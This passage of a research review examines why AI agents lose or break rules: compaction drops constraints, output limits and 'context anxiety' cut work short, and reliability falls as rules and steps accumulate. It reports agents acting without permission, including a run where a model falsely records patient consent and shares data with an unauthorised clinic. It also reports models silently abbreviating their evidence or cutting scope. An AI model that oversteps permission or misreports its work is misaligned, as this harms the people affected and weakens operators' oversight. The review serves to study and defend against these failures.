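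On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that the first compaction summary omitted an average of about one of the three rules (no copying, no internet, original work only). The average rose to nearly two by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never dropped all three.

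To see whether this led to violations, Salle and colleagues took 60 runs in which the agent hadn't broken a rule before its first compaction. For each rule at each compaction, they checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. The agent broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%), and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%).

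That is twice the rate, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. A rough calculation from these counts puts the true odds ratio anywhere between 0.6 and 7, which is consistent with either no effect or a large one. The comparison is also partly between models, since the GPT models dropped most of the rules and Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In ten of those, it did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400, so compaction can't have caused those violations. The two GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped them, but their summaries dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing is only weak evidence that losing the rules caused the violations.

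The real coding sessions were also inconclusive. Agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%).

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Setting | Rules that survived | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | One model, one compaction | In 25 of 100 sessions | In 30 of 100 sessions |
| Chen | Seven models, one compaction | In 18 of 81 runs checked | In 30% of runs |
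| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three models, many compactions | About two of three rules at the first compaction | 26 in 4,980 cases |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Coding agents with users | 81% of constraints | 33 of the 161 constraints that came up again |

The biggest difference is how often the agent has a reason to break the rule. Every run in Chen's study ends with a request to do what the rule forbids. In the inbox experiment, deleting email is the natural next step once the agent forgets that it should wait. An agent rebuilding a program can go for hours without needing the internet, whether or not it remembers the ban. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Chen's 30% is therefore an estimate for cases where a lost rule becomes relevant again, and most rules lost in ordinary work may never become relevant.

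The studies also count violations differently. The ProgramBench rate of 0.6% looks tiny because it divides each run into many short intervals, with an average of about 28 compactions and three rules per run. The 26 violations came from only 60 runs, which is much less reassuring for an operator who cares whether a whole job stays within the rules.

Summary length explains some of the difference between studies in how many rules survive. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit. When he cut the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Salle and colleagues asked for a comprehensive summary and set no word limit. Wang and colleagues set no limit either, but their models summarized sessions of 100,000 tokens in only a few hundred.

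Most of Wang and colleagues' results come from fairly small open-weight models, while Salle and colleagues used models at or near the frontier in early 2026. Better models may well write better summaries, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the others. But GPT-5.4 dropped more than half of the ProgramBench rules, so capability alone doesn't determine how many rules are kept. None of the three studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

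The mix of rules also affects the results. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always keep, while Wang and colleagues tested only constraints on how the agent should behave. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method preserved more than 29% of them, so the artificial examples don't fully explain the low figures.

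There is strong evidence that compaction removes rules, and that an agent without a rule will often break it when a task calls for breaking it. How often this happens in everyday use is still unknown.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most promising remedies store the rules separately, so they aren't lost if the summary omits them. Wang and colleagues' rule extractor is a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instructions to a list. The harness attaches this list to the end of every summary. This preserved 90–95% of rules across the three kinds of session. On questions with two possible answers, it raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54% to 93–96%.

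Those results probably overstate how well the extractor works. Each test rule began with "For the rest of this session", which makes a lasting instruction easy to spot. The extractor's prompt tells it to ignore instructions about the current task and to discard anything doubtful. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was attached to one request about one inbox, so the extractor might have discarded it. The extractor did worst on rules about what the agent may do, missing 17% of those in long chats. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a file that the agent opened.

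Chen's remedy, which he calls constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a protected store and copies them back word for word after each compaction. The harness then checks that the context still contains them. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the legitimate requests.

Pinning works only for rules that someone can quote, so it can't preserve expectations the user never put into words. Rules also change, and an agent can't reliably tell from a message alone whether it comes from someone with the authority to change them. Chen concludes that updates to pinned rules need a trusted channel outside the conversation.

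His perfect score may not carry over to longer sessions, which give the agent more chances to fail. In his main tests, the agent had to make one decision straight after compaction. In the inbox experiment, it could continue for hundreds of turns, and 13 of 100 sessions went wrong even though the user had just repeated the rule.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted the instructions from 20 real agent configurations using Claude Code's prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 53% of the safety rules survived one round, and 10% survived five. Their alternative method sorts the items into rules, procedures, beliefs, preferences and past events, then keeps the rules and procedures intact and compresses the rest. It preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds.

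This method also warns the operator when the rules don't fit. Software checks that every rule it identified is still there and marks the result as unsafe if there isn't enough room for them all. A summary can omit a rule without any such warning.

The weak point is again that the system may not recognise a rule. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" looks like an ordinary fact, but an agent that loses it could recommend a dangerous drug. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore ask a model whether removing an item would make some action unsafe, which catches more of these cases than looking for words such as "never" and "must". If the model mislabels a rule, the system is free to compress or drop it.

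Operators can also take simpler measures, such as putting rules they know in advance into the system message, if their harness preserves it, or choosing a compaction method that keeps the oldest turn. That method produced no violations in Chen's tests, but it wouldn't protect a rule that the user adds halfway through. Users can repeat a rule after each compaction if they know when one has happened. In a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to code editors, @benbrandt notes that the protocol had no way for an agent to report a compaction and suggests adding one.

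All these measures still leave it to the agent to obey the rule, whereas a gate works whether or not the agent remembers it.

### What larger windows change

A large enough context window avoids the problem for any session that fits inside it. The 157,000-token inbox that caused trouble in Wang and colleagues' experiment would take up less than a sixth of a 1-million-token window, so a harness that compacts at 90% would not have had to summarise it. In longer sessions, a larger budget reduces the number of compactions, which should help because rules disappear progressively over repeated compactions. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the average number of compactions per run fell from about 15 to two for GPT-5.4, and from about five to fewer than one for Claude Opus 4.6.

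Tasks tend to grow as context windows do, though. The 200-file review fits in a current window, but a review of 400 such files takes 1.4 million tokens and forces at least one compaction. Agents that run for days will go through many compactions. Operators may also compact early to save money, or because models often reason less well over very long inputs.

A larger window may make each compaction more severe. Wang and colleagues' summaries compressed their 100,000-token sessions by a factor of 182 on average. If summaries stayed about the same length, compacting 900,000 tokens would raise that factor to more than 1,600. A rule from the first message would also be much further from the request to summarise. Harnesses could ask for longer summaries to compensate. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions rather than whole sessions, so it is unclear whether a few severe compactions lose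 more rules than many mild ones.

An agent can also fail to follow a rule that is still in its context window, depending on where the rule appears. When gpt-oss-120b had the full 100,000-token history, with the rule in the first message, it chose the answer that followed the rule only 59 to 71% of the time. When Wang and colleagues replaced the history with a short summary and put the rule after it, just before the question, the model chose that answer at least 93% of the time.

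## How output limits shorten the evidence an agent gives

An agent that has every rule in its context may still have too little output space to show that it followed them. Evidence often takes far more text than the answer it supports. In the 200-file review, the agent can write "no security faults found" in a few tokens, but the evidence takes 100,000.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle makes this easy to calculate. It starts with N disks on one of three pegs, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the other N − 1 on top of it. The smaller stacks move the same way. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a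 total of 2<sup>N</sup> − 1.

That method works for any number of disks and takes fewer than 100 tokens to explain. Listing the moves takes much longer. Assuming ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the full list | Share of a 64,000-token limit | Share of a 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 32% |
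| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 64% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | 256% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks. Doubling it to 128,000, the current limit for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, makes room for only one more.

### Apple's experiment and the reply to it

In June 2025 this arithmetic became part of a public dispute about whether AI models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers asked for the full list of moves and checked it with a simulator. They took 25 samples per model for each puzzle and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

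Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but models began to fail at about eight. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached their limit, even though they mostly had plenty of budget left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

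In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. The first version of the reply assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, a model would run out of its 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed.

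Commenters pointed out that the models wrote the list of moves only once, at the end. Lawsen corrected the calculation, which moved the limit to 12 or 13 disks, and acknowledged that most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine. A list for nine disks takes about 5,000 tokens, or 8% of the budget, so the hard limit can't explain the collapse.

In the revised reply, Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." The quote shows that models sometimes abbreviated their answers, but not how often this caused the failures. Apple's data suggest that many failures had another cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error at around move 100 with 10 disks, and before move 50 with 12. Fifty moves take about 500 tokens, so the model made these errors long before it ran short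 of space.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate of that accuracy. Listing every move would have taken about 328,000 tokens. The test shows that the models could produce the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out move by move without a mistake.

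One of Lawsen's objections was plainly correct. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team included such cases and counted every answer as a failure, so a model that correctly recognised the puzzle as unsolvable would have scored zero.

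### Retests with shorter answers

Asking for only a few moves at a time tests the output-limit explanation directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the model had reached and running ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so a limit on the length of one response does not fully explain the failures.

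Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, a single model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves solve the puzzle.

The stepwise retest ruled out one explanation but didn't show which of the others was right. A model that understands the method perfectly will still fail an eight-disk puzzle if it gets one of the 255 moves wrong and doesn't recover. Two studies from 2026 examined this possibility more closely.

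In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave models an explicit rule for choosing which disk to move next. They used ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and asked only for a set number of opening moves. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as that number grew. The results fit a formula in which small errors in how the model picks out the relevant tokens build up until it writes a wrong one. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence against a collapse of reasoning. Output limits are also an unlikely cause, since the full ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens.

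In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also supplied the strategy, then compared asking for the whole solution with asking for one move per call, which generally worked better. For puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of an error was no more than 8% on any single step. That is far too high for listing the 4,095 moves a 12-disk puzzle requires, but low enough to correct with repeated attempts and a vote. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used one agent per move, together with voting, to solve a 20-disk puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake.

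In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) also report sharp drops in accuracy across nine puzzles for somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. None of these studies tested today's strongest models, so the puzzle size at which a model failed in 2025 is weak evidence of what Claude Fable 5.2 can do.

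The dispute is still useful for anyone who grades an agent by its full written evidence. A grader who records only that a list "failed" can't tell whether the model didn't know the method, knew it but made a slip, reached the output limit, or decided to stop.

A program that prints the moves is much better evidence of the method, because it is short and anyone can run it. But this works only because a rule determines every move. In the 200-file review, the right conclusion about each file depends on its contents, so no short program can replace the evidence.

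### Checking whether the hard limit is the cause

The output limit is the easiest of these causes to check, because the software records when a response reaches it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends measuring the truncation rate, the share of responses that stop at the token limit. If the score is low and the truncation rate is high, the tester should raise the limit and rerun the test. If almost no responses reach the limit, the problem is in the model, the prompt or the harness. In one example, raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens cut truncation from 3.0% to 0.2% and increased accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%.

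Strong recent models seldom reach a large output limit in ordinary coding tasks. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, reports 500 single-response runs per model with a limit of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached the limit, Claude Fable 5 reached it three times, and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, reached it 150 times. Raising Qwen3.8-27B's limit to 250,000 tokens only reduced that number to 124, so many of its responses would have needed far more than 128,000 tokens to finish, if they could finish at all.

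These tasks required working code, which is usually much shorter than a full record of how the model produced it. Models could reach the same limit far more often under a protocol that requires such a record.

### Limits the agent only believes it has reached

An agent may also cut its work short because it wrongly expects to run out of tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* describes a limit that can have this effect. A task budget gives Claude a running countdown of the tokens left for the whole job, including its reasoning and tool results. Claude uses the countdown to pace itself but can go over the budget, whereas the output limit cuts a response off.

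Claude's token countdown falls too quickly if the operator's software resends the full conversation with each request and also subtracts the tokens already used. Claude then finishes early, and the operator may not notice the error because the countdown is visible only to the model. If the budget itself is unrealistically small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that should take hours, Claude may refuse the job, sharply reduce its scope, or stop with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before changing anything else.

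Models can misjudge their limits without a faulty countdown. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, coined the term "context anxiety" for changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limits. Anthropic saw the same model start wrapping up its work too soon as it approached what it believed was the end of its context window. (The term is informal, and describes what models write and do rather than anything they feel.)

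Compaction freed up space but didn't solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's engineers had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to show how a harness can keep correcting for a weakness that newer models no longer have.

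### Measuring context anxiety

In *Lost in Context*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with two to 12 disks, 30 for each size they tested, and analysed 1,585 responses. They used another model to read the reasoning and look for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. They classed a failure as anxiety-driven when the tested model made such a statement and abandoned the puzzle.

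| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

After allowing for the model and the number of disks, responses that expressed this worry were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. When they were correct, they were about 54% longer. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the length of their answers by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%.

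Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the length helps cause the worry, and that models then give up on puzzles they could have solved. The first claim is hard to establish from this experiment because the researchers showed the model its finished answer and then asked for a token count. That estimate may differ from the length the model expected when it decided to stop. The accuracy gap doesn't establish the second claim either, because a model may mention length when it is already struggling.

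Some of the worry was also justified, since a model that said the 12-disk answer was too long could well have been right. The researchers meant every solution to fit within the models' output limits. But they estimated that each move takes about 25 tokens for Claude models, so a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens, and both Claude models had a limit of 64,000. For most other models, a move takes about 13 tokens, so the same solution needs about 53,000. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 had limits of 60,000, which left less than 7,000 for reasoning if it counted towards the limit.

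The detector adds more uncertainty. When three people labelled 50 of the responses, it flagged about 21% of those they considered free of the worry and missed 20% of those they thought expressed it. It also can't detect when a model stops early without giving a reason. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that inspired the term, has one of the lowest figures in the table. Another possible reason is that the puzzles were quite unlike the long coding sessions in which Anthropic noticed the problem.

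Igbinedion and colleagues tested whether training could change the behaviour by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from correct solutions that never mentioned running out of room. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. The share of responses that mentioned running out of room fell from 28% to 12% with five disks, and from 63% to 34% with seven.

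Accuracy improved much less. It rose from 76.7% to 83.3% with five disks and from 3.3% to 6.7% with seven. If each test had 30 puzzles, the model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. A comparison model, trained on correct solutions whether or not they mentioned length, fell to 46.7% with five disks, so the choice of examples seemed to matter. When the task was to find the shortest path through a small grid, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. The comparison model reached 23.3%, so most of that gain didn't depend on removing examples that mentioned length.

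The trained model wrote much longer attempts, up to 38,000 tokens even when it failed, which suggests that it did give up less often. But training on examples that never mention a shortage of room could also teach a model to stop mentioning it. That would make oversight worse if the model still left things out.

### Announced and unannounced abbreviations

The model that wrote "I'll stop here" failed a test like Apple's, but its output showed that the list of moves was incomplete and where it ended, so a reader could ask for the remaining moves or decide that the pattern was enough. If the model had stopped at the same move without comment, or skipped some moves in the middle, the reader would have had to find the gap. A simulator can find such gaps in a Tower of Hanoi solution, but most evidence from agents has no simulator to check it.

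Software can detect some missing evidence. When a response reaches the hard limit, Anthropic's interface returns the stop reason "max_tokens", and a harness can use this to request the rest. When the model ends the response itself, the stop reason is "end_turn", whether the response is complete or the model shortened it to save space. Evidence omitted because of a perceived limit can therefore be harder to detect than evidence cut off by a real one, unless the response includes a note that it stopped early.

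The announcement also has to be specific. Suppose an agent gives evidence for 131 of the 200 files and adds that "the remaining files follow the same pattern". It may have read all 200 and shortened only the write-up, or it may never have opened the last 69. Unlike the remaining moves in the Tower of Hanoi, the contents of those files can't be worked out from what came before. "I read files 132 to 200 but have not written up the evidence" and "I did not read files 132 to 200" take about the same number of tokens, but the operator can learn only from the second that the files still need a review.

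## How reliability falls as rules and steps accumulate

An agent can have every rule in its context and plenty of room to write its evidence, and still skip a file or forget to ask permission. A protocol that requires every step fails after a single such error, even if these errors are rare.

### Multiplying small errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of getting all *n* steps right is then *p*<sup>n</sup>. An agent that properly reviews 99.5% of files has about a 37% chance (0.995<sup>200</sup>) of completing the 200-file review without a miss, even though it misses only one file per review on average.

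| Reliability per file | All of 20 files | All of 200 files | All of 2,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

By the same formula, the agent needs a per-file reliability of 0.95<sup>1/200</sup> to complete all 200 reviews 95% of the time, which is about 99.974%, or one error in 3,900 files.

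This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that *p* stays the same however much work the agent has. Neither is quite true.

The share of jobs an agent completes depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of one another. If each job has 200 files, an agent that misses exactly one file in every job has a per-file reliability of 99.5% but never completes a job. Another agent that does 199 jobs perfectly and ignores every file in the 200th has the same per-file reliability, but it completes 99.5% of its jobs. An operator who needs complete jobs therefore has to count them, because the same per-file average can go with a completion rate anywhere from 0% to 99.5%.

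### Why successes cluster

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how errors combine when a model has to follow several rules in one short piece of writing. She tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of sentences. Software checked every rule, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

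With eight rules, the models followed about 41% of individual rules and followed all eight in 5.7% of responses. If errors were independent and every model had the same 41% rate, the models would have followed all eight in about 0.08% of responses (0.41<sup>8</sup>), roughly one-seventieth of the observed rate.

Part of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together. At eight rules, GPT-5.5 followed 80% of individual rules and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 12%. If each model's chance of following one rule were independent of the others, its chance of following all eight would be its rate raised to the eighth power. Averaged across models, that gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of those predicted successes.

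Successes also cluster within a model, because several rules can depend on the same feature of the text. If a prompt asks for five sentences and requires their first letters to spell a five-letter word, a model that writes four sentences breaks both rules. A refusal breaks most of the rules together, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the achievable prompts that they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its final answer as instructed in only 47% of responses. In the others, the software graded everything the model had written, including any reasoning, so the rules tended to fail together.

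For most pairs of rules, though, Vasileva found almost no connection. The average correlation between two rules was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always pass or fail together. Even this weak correlation raises the chance of following all eight rules from 0.08% to about 0.5% in a simple statistical model where some responses are better than others (a beta-binomial distribution).

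Retries are less useful when failures cluster. If each attempt at the 200-file review had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 90% of the time. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, the improvement was only about two-fifths of what would be expected if attempts were independent, because the models tended to fail the same prompts again. Retries also help only if something can recognise the successful attempt.

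Asking models to check and revise their own work helped some of them slightly, and asking them to plan first made no consistent difference. More output space also helped. With a higher output limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro began failing most of its prompts at five rules instead of three, so the lower limit had caused some of its failures.

### Each added rule makes the others harder

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, which usually makes it overestimate reliability. In Vasileva's test, the share of individual rules that models followed fell from about 72% with one rule to 41% with eight, a relative drop of roughly 8% per added rule.

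Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the effect of adding rules while keeping the tasks the same. They used 216 writing tasks with one to ten rules, and 500 Python problems with one to six rules about coding style. They then multiplied a model's success rates on the individual rules to try to predict how often it would follow all of them.

The prediction for ten rules was off by 34 percentage points on average when each rule was measured on its own, but by only two when each was measured in prompts that also contained the other nine. Multiplication therefore works quite well for these rules, as long as *p* comes from tests with all ten in the prompt.

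One coding rule limited line length. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 20% when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules required a licence notice, which may have introduced long lines. The share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed, so someone who checked only whether the code worked would have missed the drop in rule-following.

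These were models from 2024 and early 2025. For stronger models, the decline can start late and then be steep. IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), required 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in their writing. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports that the strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then got worse more quickly.

Eliav ran a similar experiment in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules covered things like length and the number of paragraphs, and each of the others required or banned a word. Each model wrote 160 essays at every rule count. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

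| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no essay from any model followed them all.

Claude Sonnet 5's error rate per rule also rose as rules were added. With ten rules, 94% of its essays followed them all, which implies an error rate of about 0.6% per rule if errors are independent. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have followed all 40 rules, but only 24% did, which implies an error rate of about 3.5% per rule. The true increase was probably larger, since the added rules concerned single words and were easier than the five about structure.

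Rewriting the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose or a table didn't reliably help. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and had no clear effect on the other. An operator who puts rules in the system message to protect them from compaction should therefore test whether the model follows them there.

Checking many rules is also hard for an AI judge. With five rules, Harada and colleagues' software found that 57% of a set of responses followed them all, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed 82%. With more rules, the software's figure fell to 21% and GPT-4o's to 66%. As rules are added, an agent would commit more violations and a reviewer of this kind would miss more of them.

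### From word counts to safety rules

An essay has to satisfy all its rules at once, and the rules can compete for the same few hundred words. Safety rules usually apply only to some steps. "Ask before deleting anything" matters only on steps that delete something, so an agent with 80 such rules may need only two or three at any moment. But it has to recognise which ones apply, and these experiments didn't test that because every rule applied to every response.

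Models also keep following some kinds of rule much better than others as rules accumulate. With eight or more rules, the models in Vasileva's study still avoided a banned word 87% of the time. Their compliance with rules about structure, such as exact word or sentence counts, fell about twice as fast as their compliance with rules about particular words and letters. A ban on one specific command is similar to a ban on a word, so agents may still follow it fairly well alongside many other rules.

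Other safety rules are harder than any in these tests. Vasileva left out every rule that would need judgement to check, such as keeping a formal tone or being factually accurate. Deciding whether an email would reveal confidential information takes that kind of judgement every time. But Chen's compaction experiments showed that models refuse some dangerous requests without any rule.

The general pattern probably holds for safety rules too. Following every rule is much harder than following any one, and adding rules makes each of them harder to follow. But the number of rules at which models stop following them reliably ranges from a handful in Vasileva's test to several dozen in Eliav's, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many safety rules an agent can follow. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and results varied widely among the models they did test.

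### One rule across a coding session

Agents also have to apply the same rule repeatedly. Coding agents typically start a session by reading a configuration file that lists the project's conventions. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed such a file across 1,650 sessions.

The rule was trivial and required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for a code-auditing system. Software checked each of about 16,000 functions for the comment. Agents never added it in sessions without the rule, so any compliance came from the file.

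McMillan varied four features of the files that developers often worry about. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What McMillan varied | Share of functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| One file, two files, or two files plus others in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |
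| No contradicting rule in another file, or one | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence of no effect is strongest for file length and the contradicting rule, where the data were about 10 and 19 times more likely, respectively, under no effect than under the alternative McMillan considered. For position and number of files, the experiment could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points. Some real projects have files of several thousand lines, far longer than any in the test.

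Compliance did fall over the course of a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of following the rule by 5.6% on average, where the odds are the chance of following it divided by the chance of breaking it. If compliance started at 80%, it would be about 69% ten functions later.

The decline varied by task. When building an analytics dashboard, the agent followed the rule in 98% of the first three functions it wrote in component files, but in only 14% of the 16th to 23rd. When it added a login system, compliance fell early and then recovered, with no overall trend. The kind of task mattered more than anything in the file's structure. Agents followed the rule in 71% of functions on the dashboard task but only 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar.

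In sessions where the agent broke the rule, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. Agents still followed the rule about 55% of the time after that, so they hadn't simply forgotten the rule. Compaction is also an unlikely cause, because the median session lasted only 14 turns.

Agents followed the rule throughout in 394 of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions that had one. Roughly 380 of those were on two short tasks that usually involved a single function. Although agents followed the rule most of the time, they followed it throughout in only about 14 of the 690 longer sessions, or 2%.

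McMillan noticed the trend while analyzing an experiment designed to test file structure, and regards it as something for others to replicate. The experiment also doesn't show why compliance fell. An agent might treat a rule about comments more casually than one about deleting data, though a harder rule would also give it more ways to fail. Claude Opus 4.7 did better, following the rule in 82% of the functions it wrote, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model.

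### The right result by the wrong route

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gives agents rules that protect people. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the records of real patient advocates, who help people get medical care. In one case, a patient needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker, and it needs the patient's permission before acting on the patient's behalf.

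Software checks each action as the agent takes it. A run passes only if the agent achieves every required outcome, has permission for each protected action, relies only on facts it has confirmed, and does nothing the case prohibits. Fourteen models tried every case three times, for 1,974 runs.

Agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs, and in 254 of those (28%) they broke at least one procedural rule. They acted without a necessary permission in 164 runs, without evidence in 126, and in a prohibited way in 88, with some runs counted more than once. Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent, and the most common was sharing the patient's information without it.

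In one run, Claude Opus 5 was helping a patient get a mobility scooter. The patient agreed that the agent could contact a primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, though it had never asked. It then gave the patient's date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic the patient hadn't authorised, citing the consent for the primary care office. All 16 runs that achieved the outcomes in this case included the false entry.

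Among runs that achieved every outcome, the share that broke a rule rose from 11% in light cases to 24% in standard cases and 45% in hard ones. The difficulty score counts features such as obstacles, parties the agent has to discover, required actions and missing permissions. Harder cases therefore generally give the agent more opportunities to make a mistake, and would be expected to produce more rule-breaking.

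A few mistakes that were particularly easy to make also raised the figure for hard cases. In seven of these cases, agents achieved all the outcomes in 52 runs but broke a rule in every one of those runs, nearly always by missing the same permission. Based on the published pass rates, the share for hard cases would be about a third without those runs. That is still well above 11%, so the seven cases explain only part of the rise.

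For the same model on the same case, runs that broke a rule took six more steps on average than runs that didn't, so the errors don't look like shortcuts. In 35% of the successful runs with a permission failure, the first failure came in the opening third of the run, which suggests that the errors weren't mainly caused by compliance declining over long sessions, as it did in McMillan's coding tasks.

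In 76% of runs, the agents opened a general guide to consent. Permission failures still occurred in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the others. The harness rebuilt a file of known facts after every action, so the agents didn't have to remember what they had found, but the file didn't list the permissions they needed.

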